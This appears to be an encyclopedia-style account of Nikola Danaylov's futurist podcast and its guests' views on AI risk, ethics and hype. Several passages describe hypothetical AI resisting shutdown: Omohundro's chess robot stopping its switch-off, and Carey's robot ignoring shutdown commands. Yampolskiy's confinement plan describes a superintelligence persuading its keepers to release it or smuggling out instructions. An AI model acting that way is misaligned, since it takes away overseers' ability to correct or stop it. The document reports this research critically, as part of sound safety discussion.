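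Rifkin and Brain disagree about who will gain from automation. In *The Zero Marginal Cost Society*, Rifkin argues that competition pushes the price of a product down towards the cost of making one more copy. As machines bring that cost close to zero, profits shrink and people share more of what they need. In the novella *Manna* by Brain, the founder of the website HowStuffWorks, the owners of the machines keep the gains and house unemployed Americans in bleak dormitories, while Australians share ownership and live well. Rifkin's argument depends on real competition. If a few companies own the machines, or the energy and land they require, those companies can keep prices above cost, and Brain's first outcome becomes more likely.

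Danaylov calls the book a bestseller. According to the release, it reached number one in several of Amazon's category lists, including biotechnology in the United States and artificial intelligence in Canada. Amazon updates such lists often, and a short burst of sales can put a book at the top of a narrow category, so these rankings are little evidence of total sales. Danaylov also gives an Amazon rating of 4.7 stars and reprints four reviews, all from admiring readers rather than professional critics. One reader, Ryan, liked that some of the experts directly contradict each other.

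Danaylov reused the title for an evening symposium in Toronto on 22 January 2025. *Conversations with the Future Symposium* (2024) lists three twenty-minute talks and a panel led by Haldenby, who had worked with Danaylov on the fictional virus episode. Danaylov spoke about how context shapes people's view of the future, the technologist Eric Boyd about living with technology and nature, and the designer Maggie Greyson about museums. None of the people in the book took part. Julie Danaylov, his wife and business manager, organised the event, and in her *Epilogue* (2025) she describes it as a sold-out, non-profit test of whether people wanted to meet in person again.

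### What if we succeed?

Danaylov's motto assumes that people who know their ends can get technology to serve them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, thinks AI makes this step dangerous. In January 2015 he drafted an open letter on the subject. It said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", according to the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015).

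Danaylov posted his 90-minute interview with Stuart Russell on 13 September 2018. In *Stuart Russell on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he called the video among the worst he had published because of a bad internet connection, but he kept it because of who his guest was. They discussed both Russell's hope that AI would bring a golden age and what Russell calls the King Midas problem. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for, so his food turned to gold too.

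AI designers have usually given a machine a fixed objective and then made it better at achieving that objective. Like Muehlhauser, Russell objects that any such objective will leave out something people care about, and the machine may then push that thing to an extreme for a small gain. In one of his examples, people ask a very capable system to make the oceans less acidic. It finds a chemical reaction that works quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. A weak system with the same objective would do little damage, so the danger grows with the machine's ability.

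Russell instead proposes three principles, which he set out in full in *Human Compatible* (2019). The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from what people do. This uncertainty is important because it gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off, whereas Omohundro's chess robot would stop them.

Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues worked this out in a 2016 paper, *The Off-Switch Game*. Suppose a robot calculates that its plan has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1 point, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets the owner decide, the owner will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so the expected value is 7. In general, if U is the unknown value of the plan,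 waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average value when bad plans are stopped and count as 0. This is never less than the expected value of acting at once or switching off.

The argument holds only if the owner judges the plan correctly and the robot remains uncertain about it. A robot that is sure of its plan gains nothing by waiting. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a robot may ignore a shutdown command if programmers make mistakes in setting up its beliefs. Learning preferences from behaviour is also hard because the same behaviour can fit very different preferences, as Armstrong and Sören Mindermann pointed out. Someone who loses at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good one who wants to lose, and an observer can't tell which from the moves alone.

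Companies have since adopted part of this approach by training language models partly on people's judgements of which answer is better. But the usual method turns those judgements into a score and trains the model to raise it, so mistakes in the score can bring back the Midas problem.

Russell's first principle covers only human preferences. The philosopher Peter Singer, whom Danaylov interviewed in late spring 2018, holds that an animal's suffering matters as much as equal human suffering. In 2022, he and Yip Fai Tse argued that AI ethics should include animals. Danaylov, a vegan, has a more self-interested worry. Mind Matters reports that he predicts AI could one day treat people the way people treat the animals they eat.

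### "Safer" rather than "safe"

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, was on the show in 2013, 2015 and 2018. Like Danaylov, he had attended Singularity University. He had already published a plan for confining a superintelligence before his first interview, despite its fairly relaxed title, *Roman Yampolskiy: Every Technology Has Both Negative and Positive Effects!* Under the plan, the superintelligence's keepers would strictly limit what it could tell them, so that it could not persuade them to release it or smuggle out instructions. He claimed only that this might delay the harm.

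Yampolskiy returned in 2015, the year he published *Artificial Superintelligence*, which treats AI safety as a branch of engineering and includes the confinement plan. In the third interview, *Roman Yampolskiy on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018), Danaylov compared him to John Connor, the resistance leader in the *Terminator* films. Yampolskiy was less hopeful than the comparison suggests. Danaylov, writing as Socrates, listed among their topics why progress leads at best to "safer" rather than "safe" AI, and the need for an AI emergency task force.

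Yampolskiy gave his reason that November in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2018). Cybersecurity experts try to reduce the number of successful attacks, but AI safety has to prevent every one, and he thinks every security system eventually fails. Even a small risk adds up, since a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year gives about a 63 per cent chance of at least one in a century.

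But the total depends on whether the yearly risk stays the same. If it started at 1 per cent and halved every year, the total would never reach 2 per cent. Yampolskiy therefore needs to show both that no system is perfect and that safety work cannot reduce the risk fast enough. He also needs to show that people could not recover from the first serious failure. That might be true of a failure by a superintelligence, but it is not true of most of the failures he cites.

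His central premise changed little between 2013 and 2018, since he had never expected confinement to last. His conclusion later became much harsher, and by 2024 he put the chance that general superintelligence would eventually destroy civilisation at close to 100 per cent. Going into 2026, he held that companies should build narrow tools for particular problems, such as curing a disease, and should not build general superintelligence at all.

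### Who gets to choose?

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. He first discussed his book on the institute's podcast, in the episode *Life 3.0* (2017). Danaylov later interviewed him for 90 minutes and posted the interview on 15 June 2018 as *Physicist Max Tegmark on Life 3.0* (2018), subtitled "What We Do Makes a Difference".

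In the book, Tegmark argues that superhuman AI is possible because no law of physics limits intelligence to living brains. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and a machine could be very good at achieving almost any goal, so the arrival of superhuman AI does not determine what happens next. Tegmark describes twelve outcomes, including a benevolent dictator, a zookeeper that keeps a few humans, and a world that gives up advanced technology. He thinks people should ask which outcome they want and work towards it, rather than ask which one is coming.

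He also explains why they should choose early. People learned to handle fire by having fires and then inventing the fire extinguisher. With nuclear weapons or superhuman AI, the first big mistake could be the last, so people need to plan before anything goes wrong.

All this makes a good case that the future is open, but a weaker one that the people who care about it can steer it. In March 2023 Tegmark's institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Russell, but none of the leading laboratories paused in response. Each could reasonably fear that its rivals would carry on. Better ethics would not remove that fear unless the laboratories could also hold one another to an agreement.

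Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, co-founded the Cambridge centre on existential risk with Tallinn. He came on the show in early 2019 to discuss his book *On the Future*. He worries especially that biotechnology and computer networks will let a handful of people cause a worldwide catastrophe. In that case, even an agreement among all the leading laboratories and governments would not be enough to prevent one.

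## From forecasts to ethics and story, 2020 to 2026

After arguing that technology is not enough, Danaylov proposed that people get their goals from stories. In 2021 he posted a book in progress, *ReWriting the Human Story: How Our Story Determines Our Future*, on his blog one chapter at a time. He also released chapters as short podcast episodes.

### An origin story for AI

For Danaylov, a story is any framework that tells people who they are, where they are going and what is good or bad. Religion, nationalism, money and capitalism all count. In *Chapter 7*, Danaylov (2021) argued that the story people have told themselves led them to the brink of the most disruptive change in their history. He thinks the old stories have become chains. Caitlin Cory quotes his warning in Mind Matters' *Peering Into the Future with Nikola Danaylov* that unless people break these chains, "they will be our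 death sentence".

This fills a gap in his motto about the how and the why. Two groups can agree on the facts and own the same machines, yet use those machines for opposite ends because they disagree about what matters. But his subtitle's claim that stories *determine* the future is hard to test. After people act, someone can always find a story behind what they did, and that story may have excused the action rather than caused it.

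Danaylov (2021), in *Chapter 11*, applied the idea to AI. He started with human dependence on machines, arguing that billions would die if people turned off every machine invented since the Industrial Revolution. He then argued that where people create AI will shape its origin story, which will determine how it treats them. An AI from a military laboratory would probably see allies and enemies, and one from a company would see customers and products. An open-source AI might see parents or friends. He thought the military and commercial kinds were most likely, given who was funding AI.

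He wrote that people have a chance of peaceful coexistence if they get the AI's story right, but that getting it wrong could lead to a "Gigawar" or extinction. His example of a wrong story is people's belief that they are the pinnacle of evolution and may use other species as they like. He pointed out that people use this story to justify killing 73 billion animals a year, plus more than a trillion aquatic creatures. A machine with the same story about itself could justify doing the same to people. He proposed a story for both people and machines that puts no species above another.

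The part about laboratories has not held up well. Anthropic and OpenAI are commercial developers, but both have supplied AI to the Pentagon. The part about stories looks better than it did in 2021. Language models learn from human writing, including stories about AI, and developers now write descriptions of the character they want a model to have. But a machine can repeat a story without acting on it. Omohundro's chess robot would still take other people's hardware after reading about equality between species, unless the reading changed its goal.

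### A critic from the Discovery Institute

Cory reviewed the chapter in *Danaylov* (Mind Matters, 2021), with a subtitle calling Danaylov's confidence in superintelligence exaggerated. She works for the Discovery Institute, which publishes Mind Matters and is best known for promoting intelligent design, the view that a designer rather than evolution alone explains living things. She liked his chapter describing technology as a tool and a mirror, but thought he had made a "fatal error" about AI.

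Cory named three doubters: the computer scientists Michael I. Jordan and Erik J. Larson, and François Chollet, then an engineer at Google. She added that AI only follows algorithms, has no creativity, understanding or experience, and succeeds only at narrow tasks.

Danaylov's claim was more cautious than she suggested. He said that experts disagree about when AI will equal human intelligence, but that most believe it "likely will" in time. Three doubters do not refute a claim about most experts. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, machine-learning researchers on average gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Danaylov was less careful in adding, without argument, that there is no reason for AI to stop at the human level.

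AI's progress since then has made much of Cory's case outdated. Now that general-purpose systems can prove new theorems, it is no longer accurate to call AI "narrow" and hard to defend the claim that it "lacks creativity". Chollet left Google and in 2025 co-founded a company that aims to build AGI. Nobody has shown that these systems have experiences, but a machine could be dangerous without them.

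Her other objection, which has held up better, was that totalitarian leaders using AI were a much more likely danger than AI overlords. She gave China's facial-recognition network as an example. Five years later, surveillance was one of Danaylov's main reasons for leaving ChatGPT.

### Storytellers, then critics

Danaylov struggled with the book and recorded no interviews for months. When he resumed in January 2022, he said he wanted to interview experts on story. He talked to the writing coach Lisa Cron, the journalist Will Storr, the literary scholar Brian Boyd and Kendall Haven, an oceanographer who had become a professional storyteller. The Zen teacher Jundo Cohen had listened to almost every episode. The book has still not appeared, although Danaylov used its title for his four lectures in August 2026.

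The dated list on Play Podcasts has 21 interviews for 2022, four for 2023 and two for 2024. Danaylov released none between October 2023 and December 2024. The show was least active in the period after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, when AI became famous.

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former research assistant to Kurzweil, was one of the four guests in 2023. Danaylov interviewed Torres for two hours in *Émile Torres on Transhumanism, Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2023). Torres said that longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, is itself one of the future's risks.

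A 2013 calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom helps explain the worry. Suppose that 10^16 people could live in the future if humanity survives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, would then save 100 million lives on average. By that arithmetic, a tiny and uncertain reduction in extinction risk outweighs ending almost any present disaster. Torres argues that such reasoning encourages indifference to poverty and climate change, and that it could tempt someone to do terrible things for the sake of an enormous benefit.

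This is a fair objection to anyone who acts on the sum alone. Many longtermists do not, because they also accept duties to people alive now and limits on what anyone may do for a good cause. The objection also does not make extinction less likely. Someone who cares only about the present generation still has a strong reason to prevent a disaster that would kill everyone in it.

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, came on in July 2025 to discuss *More Everything Forever*. Danaylov called the book a long-overdue reality check. Becker attacks technology billionaires' promises about AI, immortality and settling space. His case against Mars as a refuge is strong, because the planet has no breathable air, its soil is toxic and radiation reaches the surface. Earth would be easier to live on than Mars even after an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs.

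Becker also argues that every exponential trend ends. That is true, and it counts against Kurzweil's longest extrapolations, but it does not establish where a trend will end. AI could go well past the human level before it stops improving.

### Can a computer think in stories?

Angus Fletcher, who trained in neuroscience before earning a doctorate on Shakespeare, appeared on the show in 2022 and May 2025. He has advised Hollywood and the US Army. He claims that AI will never replace "storythinking", the human ability to imagine how one event could lead to another. Singularity Weblog describes him as known for a proof that AI cannot replicate human creativity.

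Fletcher published the argument in 2021 in the journal *Narrative*. In a story, one event causes another, which takes time. He argues that a computer's processor performs only symbolic logic, in which a statement such as "A equals B" has no before or after. A computer can therefore find that two things go together, but cannot think that one causes the other. In his view, neurons can think about causes because they evolved to try out actions.

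His premise about the hardware is wrong. A single logic gate has no memory, but engineers combine gates into circuits that store a state and update it at every clock tick. The computer's next step can then depend on earlier ones, which is how a weather model simulates a storm hour by hour. AI agents now plan long software projects, predict what a change will do and try something else when it fails. That looks very much like the causal thinking he rules out.

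The evidence on literature itself is more mixed. In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon compared short passages by trained writers and by AI, all in the style of well-known authors. Expert readers preferred the human passages when the AI worked from instructions alone, but preferred the AI's once the researchers had trained a model on an author's books. Imitating an author for a few hundred words is much easier than inventing a good novel, so Fletcher may be right about the best storytellers for now, but that doesn't justify his "never".

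The theologian Eve Poole values many of the same human traits but wants people to program them into machines, which would be pointless if Fletcher were right. In *Robot Souls & Junk Code*, Danaylov (2025) reports her view that emotions, intuition, uncertainty and even mistakes look like "junk code" to engineers but have kept the species alive.

### "A credible claim"

In March 2024, Danaylov complained that almost every startup in almost every industry was claiming a revolutionary breakthrough in AI or blockchain. That December he interviewed Jad Tarifi, head of the Tokyo startup Integral AI, who said "we now have all the ingredients for AGI" and hinted at a big announcement. Tarifi had spent nearly a decade at Google, where he started its first generative AI team.

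A year later, Integral AI said it had successfully tested "the world's first AGI-capable model", and Tarifi returned to the show. Danaylov (2025), in *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?*, wrote that he couldn't stop saying "Wow" and called this a credible claim that AGI, or at least its foundation, may have just arrived.

Tarifi described a system that plans, acts, produces its own training data and then "dreams" to consolidate what it has learned. It is supposed to keep changing its own weights, the numbers that store its knowledge, without losing old skills as it learns new ones. This loss, called catastrophic forgetting, is a difficult problem in neural networks, and solving it would be valuable even if the result were not AGI.

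Integral AI set three conditions for AGI. The system must teach itself new skills in unfamiliar areas without ready-made data or human help, do so without catastrophic risks or side effects, and use no more energy than a person learning the same skill. Because these conditions concern how a machine learns rather than how much it can do, a robot might meet all three while learning to pour liquids and still be unable to do the work of a lawyer or a physicist. The company called the model "still in its infancy".

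As evidence, it offered an interactive sandbox and a statement that robots had picked up new skills without supervision. The announcement contained no success rates, list of tasks, comparison with other systems or technical paper. The energy used to learn even one skill would have been easy to report and more informative than the whole announcement. A person runs on about 100 watts, so a skill that takes 100 hours to learn requires about 10 kilowatt-hours, which a 700-watt AI chip would use in about 14 hours.

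Tarifi also told Danaylov that his AI would be safe because it would choose whatever most increases people's collective freedom. Someone would first have to define freedom as a quantity that a machine can maximise, and any mistake in that definition would lead to Russell's King Midas problem.

Three months later Integral AI had 15 staff, had raised about $5.5 million and wanted roughly $10 million more, according to *Former Google AI researcher sets up AI robotics startup in Tokyo* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star. It had worked with the car-parts maker Denso since 2021 and was in early talks with Toyota, Sony and others. Tarifi said the next step was for someone to tell a robot to "make a coffee" and have it teach itself how. That is hard to reconcile with a December announcement that robots were already teaching themselves new skills. The company planned to launch its Genesis model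 later in 2026, having earlier planned to launch a platform of that name in 2025. No independent test appears to have followed.

Danaylov told Bloomberg that the company's claims were "extremely bold", but that a firm that can't afford to copy the dominant method has to invent a new one. That explains why a small company might try something different, but it isn't evidence that the company has succeeded. By late July 2026 he had removed "Breaking" from his post's title but left "credible" in the text. The complaint he made in 2024 would have been more useful to listeners.

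### From manifesto back to dilemma

Danaylov has been more critical of his own early enthusiasm. Around 2009 he wrote *Hamlet's Transhumanist Dilemma*, which asked whether technology would replace biology. He feared that people who became cyborgs might lose something not worth giving up even for immortality. A few months later he thought he had the answer, and in *A Transhumanist Manifesto* he urged fellow transhumanists to free themselves from biology and death.

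In *Transhumanist Manifestos and Dilemmas*, Danaylov (2024) said he was almost back where he had begun. He now thought that manifestos are often naive and dangerously utopian, and that people who act on them may use violence to build a new world on the ruins of the old one. He preferred questions he could not answer. He is honest about his change of attitude, but he gives no new argument about whether extending life would be good or bad.

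He had no such doubts about regulation. In 2025 he attacked technology companies that lobbied for a ten-year block on AI regulation, calling it a threat to freedom, safety and democracy. That July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Unlike his appeal to ethics, regulation could also bind rival companies.

In spring 2026 he revised the motto in a post titled "The Why Is a Discipline", arguing that a good why is not enough either. He used Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, to explain how AI systems can work exactly as designed and still do harm. That brings him much closer to Russell, who warns against stating a purpose badly rather than against having a bad one.

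### Leaving ChatGPT

In March 2026 Danaylov cancelled his ChatGPT subscription, switched to Anthropic's Claude and asked his audience to do the same. He explained in *Why I Cancelled ChatGPT and Switched to Claude*, written as Socrates (2026), that his reason was the companies' values, not their technology. On 27 February Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI without safeguards against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Within hours OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. Danaylov wrote that OpenAI had "sprinted to cross" the line that Anthropic had held.

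The contrast was less stark than that. OpenAI announced its deal after the Pentagon had agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Danaylov did not mention OpenAI's limits, though they may differ from Anthropic's in how well anyone can enforce them. Anthropic had not refused all military work, either. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, reported that OpenAI had replaced Anthropic on a contract worth up to $200 million.

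The robotics researcher Missy Cummings criticised Anthropic for taking so long to discover that its technology did not belong in weapons. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that models like Claude make too many mistakes to control any weapon and would kill noncombatants. The Pentagon would not tell the newspaper whether it was still using Claude, including in the war with Iran.

Danaylov had other complaints about OpenAI, including its president's donations to a pro-Trump fund and the money going into a campaign against politicians who favour AI regulation. He also cited OpenAI's estimate that about half a million users a week show signs of mania or psychosis. That figure is alarming, but it does not show how many were ill before they used ChatGPT.

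Danaylov argued that a boycott gives customers leverage, and this one did have a visible effect, since Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States. By linking to a boycott movement, he departed from his original method. In 2010 he had told listeners to make up their own minds, and as late as 2023 he described himself as a midwife to their ideas who did not promote any movement.

### "The universe wakes up"

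Danaylov made his longest criticism of Kurzweil in *The Technological Singularity as Story*, a Philosophy Portal interview with the philosopher Cadell Last. He also released it as episode 333 in July 2026. Kurzweil divides cosmic history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of intelligence through matter, when the universe "wakes up". Danaylov objects that this is teleology, the belief that things develop towards a purpose. He calls it creationist in character because it gives humanity a special place in the cosmos and promises immortality and abundance. He says evolution branches in every direction and has no end point.

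He credits two guests with freeing him from this view. The novelist Karl Schroeder told him to treat the singularity as one camera lens among several and to change lenses occasionally. In February 2026 the historian Ada Palmer explained that people who declare a golden age, such as the Renaissance, have to invent a dark age before it. Each university department dates the Renaissance differently because each tells a different story about what mattered.

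Palmer's point applies to the six epochs. Someone who cared about species diversity, for example, would divide the same history differently and might not put technology near the top. But the label "creationist" is unfair, because a process can have a direction without a purpose, as a river does, and eyes evolved many times without anyone intending them. Kurzweil's last epoch is a very speculative forecast, but its resemblance to heaven does not make it false. Danaylov had objected when Lanier made a similar comparison.

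His more important objection is to the idea that technology's course is inevitable. If nobody can steer technology, he told Last, people might as well watch Netflix and eat pizza. He argues that fascist, communist and democratic states used much the same technology in the twentieth century, so the big choices are ethical and political.

The example shows that people can use a technology in very different ways, but not that they can choose which technologies arrive. Three rivals, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, all built rockets, and two of them also built nuclear weapons, which is roughly what a believer in unstoppable progress would expect. Danaylov's argument would be stronger with cases in which people held a technology back. Most countries have never built nuclear weapons, and no country has permitted human cloning as a routine way to have children.

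He also told Last that AI can process almost unlimited data but must get its sense of good and bad from people, through training and instructions. He believes people will remain the smarter species as long as they control this "context". Yet a machine could surpass people at nearly every task while still pursuing goals it got from them. Russell's off-switch work addresses whether people could then correct a mistake in those goals.

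### Late 2026

As of 28 November 2026, the newest episode on the Singularity Weblog home page was an interview with Julia Lampert, a futurist and the author of *Becoming AI Native*. Danaylov released it after 6 August, when his numbered list still ended with the interview with Last. The book's subtitle, "How Individuals, Businesses and Nations Must Redesign Themselves", fits oddly with Danaylov's insistence that technology should adapt to people's goals, but he has always booked guests he might disagree with. Earlier in the year he also interviewed Steven Kotler on "godlike power" and "stone age minds", and Peter Leyden, who expects AI to help reinvent America by 2050.

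The home page lists 7 million total downloads, up from 4 million in the 2016 donation notice. Neither figure comes with an explanation of how downloads were counted.
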